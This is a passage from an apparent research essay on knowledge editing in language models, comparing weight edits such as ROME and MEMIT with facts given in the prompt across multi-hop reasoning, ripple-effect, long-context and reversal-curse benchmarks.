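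Letting the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, and to 37.3% on two-hop questions. The key formula may explain why this helps. A model that reasons in writing can first answer who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is, which is a recall question with the subject's name in it. Once it has written "Rishi Sunak", the edited fact is in the text, and the model can reason from it as it would from a fact in the prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving the fact out of the weights.

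A correct final answer can also rest on wrong steps. In *PokeMQA*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked edited models to split each question into sub-questions and answer them in order, then checked every step. When LLaMA-2-7B was edited with ROME, one case at a time, it got the final answer right on 13.1% of questions but every step right on only 5.4%. Results with MEMIT were slightly better, at 15.0% and 6.4%. With fine-tuning, the model got many more final answers right, at 28.2%, but got every step right on only 7.3% of questions.

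Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits separately as sentences. The model splits the question into sub-questions and drafts an answer to the first. A search program then retrieves the most similar stored sentence. If that sentence contradicts the draft, the model takes its answer from the sentence, then moves on to the next sub-question. In the prime minister example, the model might draft "Boris Johnson", replace it with "Rishi Sunak" when the search returns the sentence about Sunak, and move on to the sub-question of who is married to him. MeLLo thus supplies facts in context one at a time, as the reasoning needs them.

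MeLLo's scores depend heavily on the model. With Vicuna-7B, Zhong and colleagues reported 20.3% when the store held the edits for one case and 10.2% when it held those for all 3,000. Gu and colleagues tested it with a version of GPT-3.5 and got 57.4% and 35.3% respectively, but with one case edited, only 28.8% of GPT-3.5's answers had every step right. On a companion set of questions about real changes in the world, LLaMA-2-7B using MeLLo scored 97.7% but had every step right in only 0.2% of cases. Gu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, noting that the weaker model had beaten GPT-3.5.

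The fairest comparison of the two routes uses one model and splits the questions into steps for both. With LLaMA-2-7B on the invented edits, MeLLo beat ROME by 33.6% to 13.1% on final answers, but only by 9.9% to 5.4% when every step had to be right. Text still has an advantage here, but a much smaller one than the headline scores suggest. MeLLo scored low partly because the model had to judge for itself whether a fetched sentence was relevant. When Gu and colleagues gave that job to a separately trained program, LLaMA-2-7B got 30.6% of questions right at every step.

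### Errors in the benchmark

*DeepEdit* (2024) reported that when the edits for all 3,000 MQuAKE cases are applied together, 998 of the expected answers are wrong, because an edit made for one case changes a fact that another case relies on. For example, one case changes the official language of Helsinki to the Black Speech of Tolkien's novels. Another makes Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, and its expected answer assumes that people in Helsinki still speak Finnish.

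Zhong and colleagues released a corrected set in September 2024. It made little difference to their results for ROME, which they had first reported as 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after. They had edited one case at a time, and conflicts of this kind arise only when several cases are edited together.

In a fuller audit, *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, a different group (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that 672 of the original 3,000 cases leave out information in all three versions of the question, and that 633 such cases remain in the corrected set. One question is supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks only for Mohler's own. This error could exaggerate the harm done by editing. Before the edit, a model might get the right answer by luck, since Mohler and his employer may well share a religion. After an edit that gives Mohler a new employer, no reasonable reading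 of the question leads to the expected answer.

Even if GPT-J had answered all 633 faulty questions correctly before editing and none of them afterwards, its score on the remaining questions would still have fallen from about 25% to about 9%. The true effect of the faulty questions is probably much smaller, so the finding holds, though the size of the drop is less certain than the published figures suggest.

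The errors matter more for methods that keep edits as text, at least for the better ones. Zhong, Lu and colleagues' own method, GWalk, stores edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. With Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 cases edited, fixing the errors raised its score from 39.6% to 71.5%. MeLLo hardly benefited in a similar comparison, because it often fetches the wrong sentence. When asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, it fetched an edit about the head of CBS. Li, Tian and colleagues report in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* that most newer methods for multi-hop editing still split the question and fetch edited facts one hop at a time. With these methods, one bad match can still lead to a wrong final answer.

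### Why an edit can come too late

When a model answers without written reasoning, it has to complete every hop in order in one pass through its layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in unedited models with up to 70 billion weights. In the paper's example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono.

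To find out what a hidden state represented, the researchers copied it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe something. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity (here Lennon) first became readable at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer at around layer 17. The second hop therefore uses later layers than the first. A model could know that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono but store that fact in layers the computation has already passed through by the time Lennon appears.

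Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This figure is a ceiling because any successful pair counted, but it shows that the model often had the knowledge it needed and failed to retrieve it in time.

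A weight edit puts a fact at a particular layer, so it can easily run into the same problem. Suppose ROME writes the fact about Sunak into layer 5, but the model doesn't work out that Stonehenge is in the United Kingdom until layer 8. By then the computation has passed the edited layer, and later layers may still supply Johnson. Writing the fact into layer 20 would avoid this, but when asked about the prime minister's wife, the model would then reach Sunak late, with few layers left in which to look up whom he married.

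He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested whether depth matters in this way. They applied ROME at different layers of the 28-layer GPT-J and asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE with a prompt that discouraged written reasoning. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 cases and the second in 359. They also measured specificity, which is how often the model keeps its original answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. All results are percentages.

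| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Edits to first-hop facts worked best in early layers and edits to second-hop facts worked best in late layers, as the explanation predicts. An editor can't choose the right depth in advance, because the same fact will be the first hop of some questions and the second hop of others.

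Late edits also carry over less well to rewordings of a prompt. He and colleagues compared the model's keys for a prompt's original wording and for a rewording. On a scale where 1 means that the keys point in the same direction, their average similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. By the formula above, a less similar key generally receives less of the change. When the edited fact was the second hop, the model recalled it from a reworded prompt 79.7% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 28.1% after one at layer 20. Late edits did better on the two-hop questions despite this weakness, so the evidence for the timing problem is stronger than it appears from the raw scores.

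He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers at once, so that a copy would be available whenever the model needed it. This raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity fell sharply and the model's writing became repetitive.

The improvement may also overstate how well the model chains facts. All of it came from questions where the edited fact was the second hop, and the right answer to such a question is always the new object. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" is Spain. A model that answered "Spain" to nearly everything after the edit would do well on these questions without any chaining, and a specificity of 17% suggests that something like this happened. When the edited fact was the first hop, repeating the new object could not give the right answer, and six copies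 did slightly worse on those questions than one copy at layer 5.

The model did tend to answer with the new object. For first-hop edits, He and colleagues counted how many more questions the model would have got right if they had removed the new object from its possible answers. The new object blocked about 30% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct after an edit at layer 5, and about 56% after edits at six layers, compared with 3% in the unedited model. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger signal that competes with the old fact rather than erasing it. Consistent with this, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely words in 46% of cases after an edit.

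These results come from one small model, two-hop questions and one editing method, but *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* supports the main point. It found that models retrieve facts about an unstated subject from deeper layers than the shallow ones that editors usually change. This favors the format view, since a better editor might avoid such failures.

### Similar storage and uneven ripples

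Depth doesn't explain why some consequences of an edit follow and others don't. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in how similarly a model stores two facts. For each fact, they computed the gradient of the probability of its answer, which is a list of how much that probability would change if each weight increased slightly. They then took the cosine between the gradients for the edited fact and the related one:

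GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where q is a question, a is its answer, and the gradients are taken over the model's weights. A cosine near 1 means that the two answers depend on the weights in nearly the same way, so that a small change which makes one likelier will usually make the other likelier too. A cosine near 0 means that the change will do little for the other answer.

GradSim is directly linked to ROME's keys. For a single matrix W and a single token, the gradient is δkᵀ, where k is the key and δ is a column vector that depends on the answer. The inner product of two such gradients is (δ₁ · δ₂)(k₁ · k₂). If two questions produce unrelated keys at a layer, k₁ · k₂ is close to zero, and so is the similarity of their gradients there. GradSim can therefore be seen as a broader version of the condition derived above.

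Qin and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim correlated positively, at up to 0.85, with how well an edit spread to a related fact. They found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should leave unchanged. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves over a quarter of the variation unexplained, and they say they have shown only a correlation.

Their examples of failure are more informative than the correlation. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A fact and its negation had very similar gradients, so making one more likely also made the other more likely. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. In this case the gradient for the edited fact was more similar to the gradient for that answer than to the gradient for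 the correct one, "Arabic". In a model trained on Chinese and English, the gradients for a fact in the two languages had almost nothing in common, and an edit made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

(Qin and colleagues summarize all three failures as cases of low similarity. That fits the failure across languages, but the negation failure came with high similarity.)

This is close to the opposite of what Stich meant by inferential integration. Someone who believes that DiCaprio is Syrian, and that most Syrians speak Arabic, may infer from the content of those beliefs that he speaks Arabic. A weight edit instead spreads to whatever the model stores in a similar way. That is often a real consequence of the edited fact, since related facts tend to occur together in the training text, but it can also be something that contradicts it. So before we count an edit's effect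 on many other answers as evidence of belief, we need to know whether those are the answers that should change.

### The missing test on current models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models that are several years old. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023. Biran and colleagues studied a 70-billion-weight model but didn't edit it.

In the most helpful experiment, researchers would edit facts into a large current model with public weights, using ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and confirm that it recalls them in several wordings. They would then ask it multi-hop questions from a corrected benchmark, with and without written reasoning, and check the steps as well as the final answers. Finally, they would ask the unedited model the same questions with the new facts in its prompt.

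It's hard to guess how this would turn out. Larger models usually have more layers in which to complete each hop. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the bridge entity first became readable at around layer 27 of 80 and the final answer at around layer 31, with plenty of layers left. But an edit in an early layer could still come too late for a second hop. Current models also commonly reason in writing before they answer, which would probably hide much of the problem because each written step turns a hop into a recall question. If edited models did well only when they could write out their reasoning, they would be recalling individual facts from the weights and combining them in the text.

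## Whether a fact in the prompt reaches further

In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't need a formula like ROME's. While the model processes the question, attention can draw at every layer on the sentence that states the new fact, so a contextual fact should be less prone to the timing problem described above. If the model identifies the country Stonehenge is in only after the layer that ROME would have edited, later layers can still attend to a sentence about Sunak.

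This is a reason to expect a fact in the prompt to affect more of the model's inferences than a fact edited into the weights. But the model still has to identify the fact as relevant and combine it correctly with other facts.

### Giving Prince a new sibling

Cohen and colleagues compared facts given in the prompt with facts edited into the weights by testing what follows from an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 invented changes to random facts and 1,000 to facts about popular subjects. It scores each edit on six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

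| Criterion | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Whether facts that follow from the relation's own logic change too | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | Whether the model can go from the edited fact to a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Whether the model can reach the edited fact from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
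| Subject aliasing | Whether the edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Whether other correct answers to the same question survive | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Whether the subject's unrelated facts survive | Prince's mother is the same |

Only the first three criteria test whether the model draws conclusions, and they differ in how easily a model could pass by copying. The right answer to the question about Paisley Park Records is "Nicholas Carminowe", which a model could copy from the prompt. The question about professions is harder to answer by copying, because the model has to recall Carminowe's profession and connect it with Prince.

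Weight edits did poorly when Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an older method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local change. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition. MEND scored higher on logical generalization, at 39.1%, but only 17.0% and 13.6% on composition. Logical generalization was especially poor for edits to popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, it fell from 53.8% on random facts to 5.5% on popular ones, perhaps because a change to a famous person or place affects many more facts.

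For the prompt, the researchers used the "Imagine that" sentence without further instructions or examples. Averaged over the three sets of facts, it scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 29 points higher in LLaMA (7 billion weights).

The prompt's advantage over ROME varied more than the averages show. On random facts, LLaMA's average rose from 48.7% with ROME to 82.5% with the prompt, but its score for logical generalization rose only half as much, from 54.3% to 71.1%. Some of the prompt's advantage therefore came from criteria that involve little or no inference. ROME did clearly better in one case: on recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% on Compositionality I with the prompt and 54.3% with ROME. But on popular facts, the same model scored 92.4% on that test with the prompt and 29.4% with ROME, so it's hard to draw a general lesson from the reversal.

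GPT-3, which the researchers could test only through its prompt, had the most uneven results. It combined the new fact with its stored knowledge well, scoring 100%, 83.3% and 86.1% on Compositionality I for recent, random and popular facts. On logical generalization it scored only 33.3%, 69.0% and 31.0%. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, it declined to answer 49%, using phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery", while LLaMA declined 28%.

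Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Under one of the benchmark's hand-written rules, siblings have the same mother, so Carminowe's mother is now Prince's mother. But someone asked only to imagine that the two were siblings might reply that they could be half-brothers, or that the story doesn't settle it. Hase and colleagues' worry that many changes have no definite consequences applies here, and the word "imagine" probably makes the problem worse. Nobody in this experiment tried a plainer wording, so we can't say how many of the refusals "imagine" caused.

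Failures with the prompt were also generally milder. The researchers labelled 200 wrong answers for each method. With LLaMA, 20.5% of ROME's failures gave the old answer and 34.5% gave something wrong or irrelevant. With the prompt, these figures were 11% and 18%, and the remaining 71% were refusals. A model that says it doesn't know who the prime minister's wife is has made more use of the new fact than one that still answers Carrie Johnson.

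RippleEdits' filters are the right way to isolate inference, since they leave out edits that the model can't recall and questions about facts it never learned. But they mean that ROME and the prompt were not necessarily scored on the same edits, and they also removed some weak results for the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-2 XL and GPT-J out of the in-context tests because no more than a fifth of the edits in any set passed the filters. Many more passed when the researchers edited these models' weights, so the small models must often have failed to repeat a fact stated in the prompt. The comparison therefore covers only models that could use a prompt reasonably well, though that includes every model people now use.

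### When a contextual fact spreads too far

A bare sentence can also change answers that have nothing to do with it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, measured this problem and proposed a remedy called IKE (in-context knowledge editing). IKE puts up to 32 worked examples in the prompt before the question. Each example states some other new fact, then gives a question and the right answer to it. There are three kinds:

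- A copy example asks for the new fact in its original words. If the new fact is that the US president is Biden, the question is who the US president is.
- An update example asks for it in other words. If Einstein's field is now mathematics, the question is which subject he studied.
- A retain example asks about something else. If Messi now plays tennis, the question is who produced Google, and the answer is still Larry Page.

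A search program picks examples that resemble the edit. The model is supposed to learn from these examples when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it.

The test set was CounterFact. One of its edits changes Leonardo Balada's workplace to Paris. After that edit, the model should answer "Paris" to a reworded question about Balada but still answer "Pittsburgh" to a question about Carlo Rovelli. An answer counts as right if the model gives it a higher probability than the alternative. These are the percentages of right answers for GPT-J.

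| Method | Right on rewordings | Right on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without update examples | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without retain examples | 99.8 | 11.5 |

With only the new fact in its prompt, GPT-J would usually place Rovelli in Paris along with Balada. OPT, a larger model with 175 billion weights, had the same problem, keeping only 32.3% of neighbouring facts when given the new fact alone. With IKE it kept 85.1%, close to the 86.9% it got right with no edit. Most of this improvement comes from the retain examples. Without them, the model seems to learn from the remaining examples that the answer is always whatever the new fact mentions.

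ROME's edits spread too far to other questions about the same subject, while the bare prompt's spread too far to other subjects when the question asks for the same relation. Zheng and colleagues also compared how strongly the model favoured the new object for the edited question and for other questions about the same subject. For 24.1% of ROME's edits there was almost no difference, so the new object had become a likely answer to nearly anything about that subject. With the bare prompt, this happened for 1.0% of edits. ROME's edits spread this way because the key in its formula identifies the subject, so the change applies wherever the subject appears. With the bare prompt, the model seems to use the sentence as a hint about what kind of answer is wanted.

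Neither pattern is what we would expect of a belief. Someone who learns that Balada worked in Paris doesn't conclude that Rovelli did.

These were old models without instruction training, and current ones may copy less. But the same difficulty appears in newer work on small models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that an earlier system for choosing examples had learned to discard the retain examples, because its training rewarded only successful edits. With that system, Llama-3.2-3B gave the new fact 87.1% of the time but kept only 41.0% of neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues trained a replacement for all three goals, which raised these figures to 91.1% and 63.4%, though more than a third of the neighbouring facts still changed.

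IKE's tests provide little evidence about whether a model infers a fact's consequences, since a reworded question still tests recall. Wang and colleagues define a general edit as one that also reaches whatever logically depends on the fact, but they measure generality with paraphrases. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE with Llama-2-7B scores 99.6% on the edited questions and 70.8% on "portability", which covers questions related to the edit.

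### How long a chain a model can follow

RippleEdits tests inferences of at most two hops, which combine one fact from the prompt with facts from the weights. Detkov and colleagues tested longer chains on 15 open models, with either all of the facts in the prompt or none of them. They turned off the models' written reasoning, so each model had to answer immediately.

The researchers built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, in which each step had a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between two people who were not adjacent in the chain. When the facts were in the prompt, every person and thing had an invented name, so the model couldn't rely on stored knowledge. The prompt also contained sixteen decoy chains that used the same relations, so the model couldn't answer by looking for the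 only year of birth in the text. When the facts were not in the prompt, the researchers used only chains whose facts the model could recall one at a time.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the three models described in most detail, answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt. Accuracy then fell quickly. Kimi scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while the other two had fallen to chance by six. With the same kinds of facts in the weights, the models scored 37–64% at two hops and 12% or less from four hops on.

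Biran and colleagues' work on timing suggests an explanation for both results. A model can reach the second hop too late to use a stored fact, but it can still use a fact in the prompt. Long chains should fail in the prompt too, because each hop depends on the one before it and the number of layers is limited. Detkov and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so this explanation remains a guess.

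The stored facts in this experiment came from the models' original training rather than from edits, so it doesn't compare weight edits with prompts. But it shows that facts can combine poorly in a single pass even when a model learned them in the ordinary way, which is presumably close to the best case for the weights. GPT-J likewise scored poorly on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions before any editing. So when a model fails to draw a two-hop consequence from an edited fact, part of the failure probably comes from how models chain stored facts in general rather than from the edit.

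In another condition, the prompt stated the facts with their real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops they scored 36–71%, far more than the sum of their scores from the prompt alone (4–29%) and from memory alone (2–6%). Each source seems to make the other more useful, though real names may simply be easier to keep track of than invented ones.

The researchers' other task was more abstract, and the models did much worse on it. The prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, each with a meaningless two-letter label and about three links on average. The same three models named a node directly linked to a given one 99–100% of the time. When asked for a node exactly two hops away, they succeeded 9–40% of the time, and at three hops, 12–24%. A random guess would be right roughly 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three, so the models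 did no better than guessing at three hops. At two or more hops, they also correctly counted the nodes at a given distance at most 16% of the time and listed them all at most 12% of the time.

Models that never missed a two-hop question about people and films did badly on the network question, though both tasks put every fact in the prompt. The network question isn't hard for a person with a pencil, who can pick any neighbour of the starting node, pick one of that neighbour's other neighbours, and check that it isn't also linked to the start. One difference between the tasks is that a question like "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" names each relation in order, and each step has one answer. The network question doesn't say which neighbour to go through, so the model has to choose a bridge entity itself, without writing it down. The labels and the dense list of links may also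 have made the task harder, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The two tasks suggest that contextual facts combine very reliably when the question specifies a short chain of steps between them, and poorly when the model has to find the chain in one pass. This qualifies but doesn't refute the context view's claim that facts in the prompt combine readily with others, because a person who had to answer at once would also struggle with six-hop questions, and Stich requires only potential paths of inference. A model has many more of these paths when it can write out its steps.

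### Long prompts and questions that share no words with the fact

In most of these tests, the question contains strong clues about which sentence matters. A question about Prince's siblings shares two important words with a sentence about Prince's sibling, and attention is good at matching repeated words. In real use, the relevant fact may be one sentence in a long document, and the question may use none of its words.

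*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases. It hides a sentence such as "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" among extracts from books and asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. About 7% of the words in the questions also appear in the relevant sentence, compared with about 90% in the standard test of this kind. The researchers also removed anything else in the text that could pass for an answer.

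The wording of the question doesn't show which sentence answers it, so this comes closer than the chain questions to what Fodor called isotropic thinking, in which any fact might be relevant.

Models did well on short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3% at its best on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, eleven of the thirteen models fell to less than half of their short-text scores, though all of them were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. They had the background knowledge, since they had used it in the short texts. The task became much easier when Modarressi and colleagues put matching words back in, but accuracy dropped sharply when the matching words were in irrelevant sentences instead.

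The best newer models do much better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, repeated part of the test with texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 240,000 tokens. One hidden sentence mentions that a character has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The table shows how many of 16 questions some of the models got right when they gave only an answer.

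| Model | One hop, 10,000 characters | One hop, 1 million | Two hops, 10,000 characters | Two hops, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

With 16 questions per cell, a difference of two or three means little, but the larger drops are informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every two-hop question in the short text, so it could connect Brandade with fish. It also answered every one-hop question in the long text, so it could find the sentence about the vegan. But it failed most two-hop questions in the long text, which required both. Whether it used the fact in the long text therefore depended on how directly the question pointed to it. GPT-5 hardly had this problem, which suggests that the limit on using facts in the prompt isn't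 permanent.

Length alone does less harm than these results might suggest. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, the prompt stated in separate places that Himalaya Inc. had launched a product called FitBand and that the company was based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had to name the smart wearable that a company based in Mumbai had launched. They answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. Here the question shared words with both facts, and the thousands of other sentences in the prompt were about different things.

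Having many sentences in the prompt is less of a problem than having similar ones. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 500 closely related facts about drugs into a prompt and asked two-hop questions about them. The model got 6 of 19 right. When a separate program fetched only the relevant facts for each hop, much as MeLLo does, 15 of 19 answers were right. This is a large gap, though from a very small sample.

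Models' accuracy also depends on how the facts are arranged. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models do best when facts appear in the order in which a proof would use them, and that shuffling them severely reduces accuracy. Accuracy also falls when unrelated documents separate the facts. Neither change alters what the facts imply. People also reason worse when facts are presented in a confusing order, but once they have taken in two facts, the order in which they heard them usually matters much less.

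### What written reasoning changes

Most of the failures above came from models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, which is not how people use the strongest models today. Detkov and colleagues give no results with reasoning turned on, so we don't know how much longer a chain their models could follow with it. Other tests suggest reasoning helps a good deal, at least with short chains.

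*Omanic* (2026) looked at multi-hop questions for which a model could answer every hop separately. Without written reasoning, models got only about 60% of these questions right. Writing out the steps lowered the error rate at every hop, but errors still became more common towards the end of the chain.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on their questions about hidden sentences. They compared a prompt that asked for an answer and the supporting line numbers with one that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning prompt raised accuracy by an average of 27.2 points on two-hop questions and 8.5 points on one-hop questions. Part of this gain came from dropping the line numbers and the strict output format, which some models handled badly. On the shortest texts, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B got 8 of 16 two-hop questions right when it gave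 only an answer, and 1 of 16 when it also had to cite lines. When both prompts asked for line numbers, reasoning added 12.3 points on two-hop questions and 2.2 on one-hop questions, and every model improved on the two-hop ones.

Written reasoning may help more at two hops because it brings the question closer to the fact. Once a model has written that Brandade is made from salt cod, it only has to look for someone who doesn't eat fish, which is the one-hop question most of these models could already answer. Edited models benefit from written reasoning in much the same way.

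Reasoning models can still miss the right sentence. Modarressi and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested also did worse on long texts, especially beyond 16,000 tokens. In the later tests, the two-hop score of o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, fell from 11 of 16 at 10,000 characters to 2 of 16 at 700,000. To write a useful intermediate step, a model has to think of the right connection, and if it knows only that someone has been to Dresden, it can't tell which of the city's many buildings to look for.

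## Reversed relations

Anyone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother is already committed to Cruise being her child, and needs no second fact to see it. (RippleEdits contains some reversals, such as the one about Prince's sibling, but it scores them together with other inferences.)

This makes reversal a stringent test. Stich allows that people miss many consequences of their beliefs, and we don't fault someone for missing a remote one. But if someone accepted that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and denied that Cruise is Pfeiffer's child, we would doubt that they had understood the first statement.

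### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, so that its earlier training could not have included them. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always appeared with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third set of thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. The dataset had 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

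The researchers then asked about the first two sets in new wordings. For description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion weights) gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question contained the description. When the question contained the name, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in the reverse order. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

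For the name-first facts, the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of the twelve models they fine-tuned, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Training on more documents didn't help, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

Berglund and colleagues noted that the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, they stated each fact in one order and asked about it in the other. Four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in seven of the eight tests and 97% in the eighth. This control is weaker than it looks, because the fact was right next to the question and a model could do well by copying whichever half the question left out.

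"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. The paper treats this result as tentative because GPT-4's training data could not be inspected.

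### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison with the prompt much fairer. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put all of the documents in its prompt, or an eighth of them for the largest sets. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several candidates, without listing the candidates in the question.

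On the celebrity data, the model reversed facts almost perfectly from the prompt. The prompt described dozens of people, so the model could not have done this by copying the only name there. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. The score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse, and the model would presumably have scored closer to chance on a test without this bias.

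The prompt's advantage was smaller on a second set of facts, which compared invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may partly explain the smaller advantage, because accuracy with facts in the prompt fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

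Their third dataset was closer to how people acquire knowledge. It described 110 categories of animals and objects in short articles, using a real-world hierarchy but replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts in the training data can help a model infer the reversed one. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which helps it conclude that eagles are birds, even if only by association. So models can sometimes reverse facts learned through fine-tuning, although they still did clearly better when the facts were in the prompt.

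Neither prompting nor fine-tuning worked well on held-out categories. For these, the training text gave only the parent category (say, that eagles are birds), and the models were tested on everything that followed from it. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped. This counts against a simple form of the context view, since all the necessary facts were supposed to be available. The advantage of the prompt also depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse on syllogisms with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

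For their remedy of training on inferences drawn in context, Lampinen and colleagues generated the inferences in two ways:

- A local prompt shows the model one sentence at a time and asks for rephrasings and whatever follows from that sentence alone. One of its worked examples turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
- A global prompt shows the model the whole training set, then picks out one document and asks for all its consequences in light of the others.

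Training on the original text plus these inferences brought reversal performance on the celebrity data close to the level reached with the facts in the prompt. Splitting the documents into single sentences also helped. When a document repeats a fact, the model can predict the repetition from the earlier text, so training does less to store the fact in the weights.

This fix is useful, but it changes what a reversal question measures. The local prompt includes an explicit instruction to write reversals, so the new training text will usually contain the sentence being tested. The model drew the inference while reading a prompt, and the fine-tuned model may only be recalling the result.

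### Failing to recall or failing to infer

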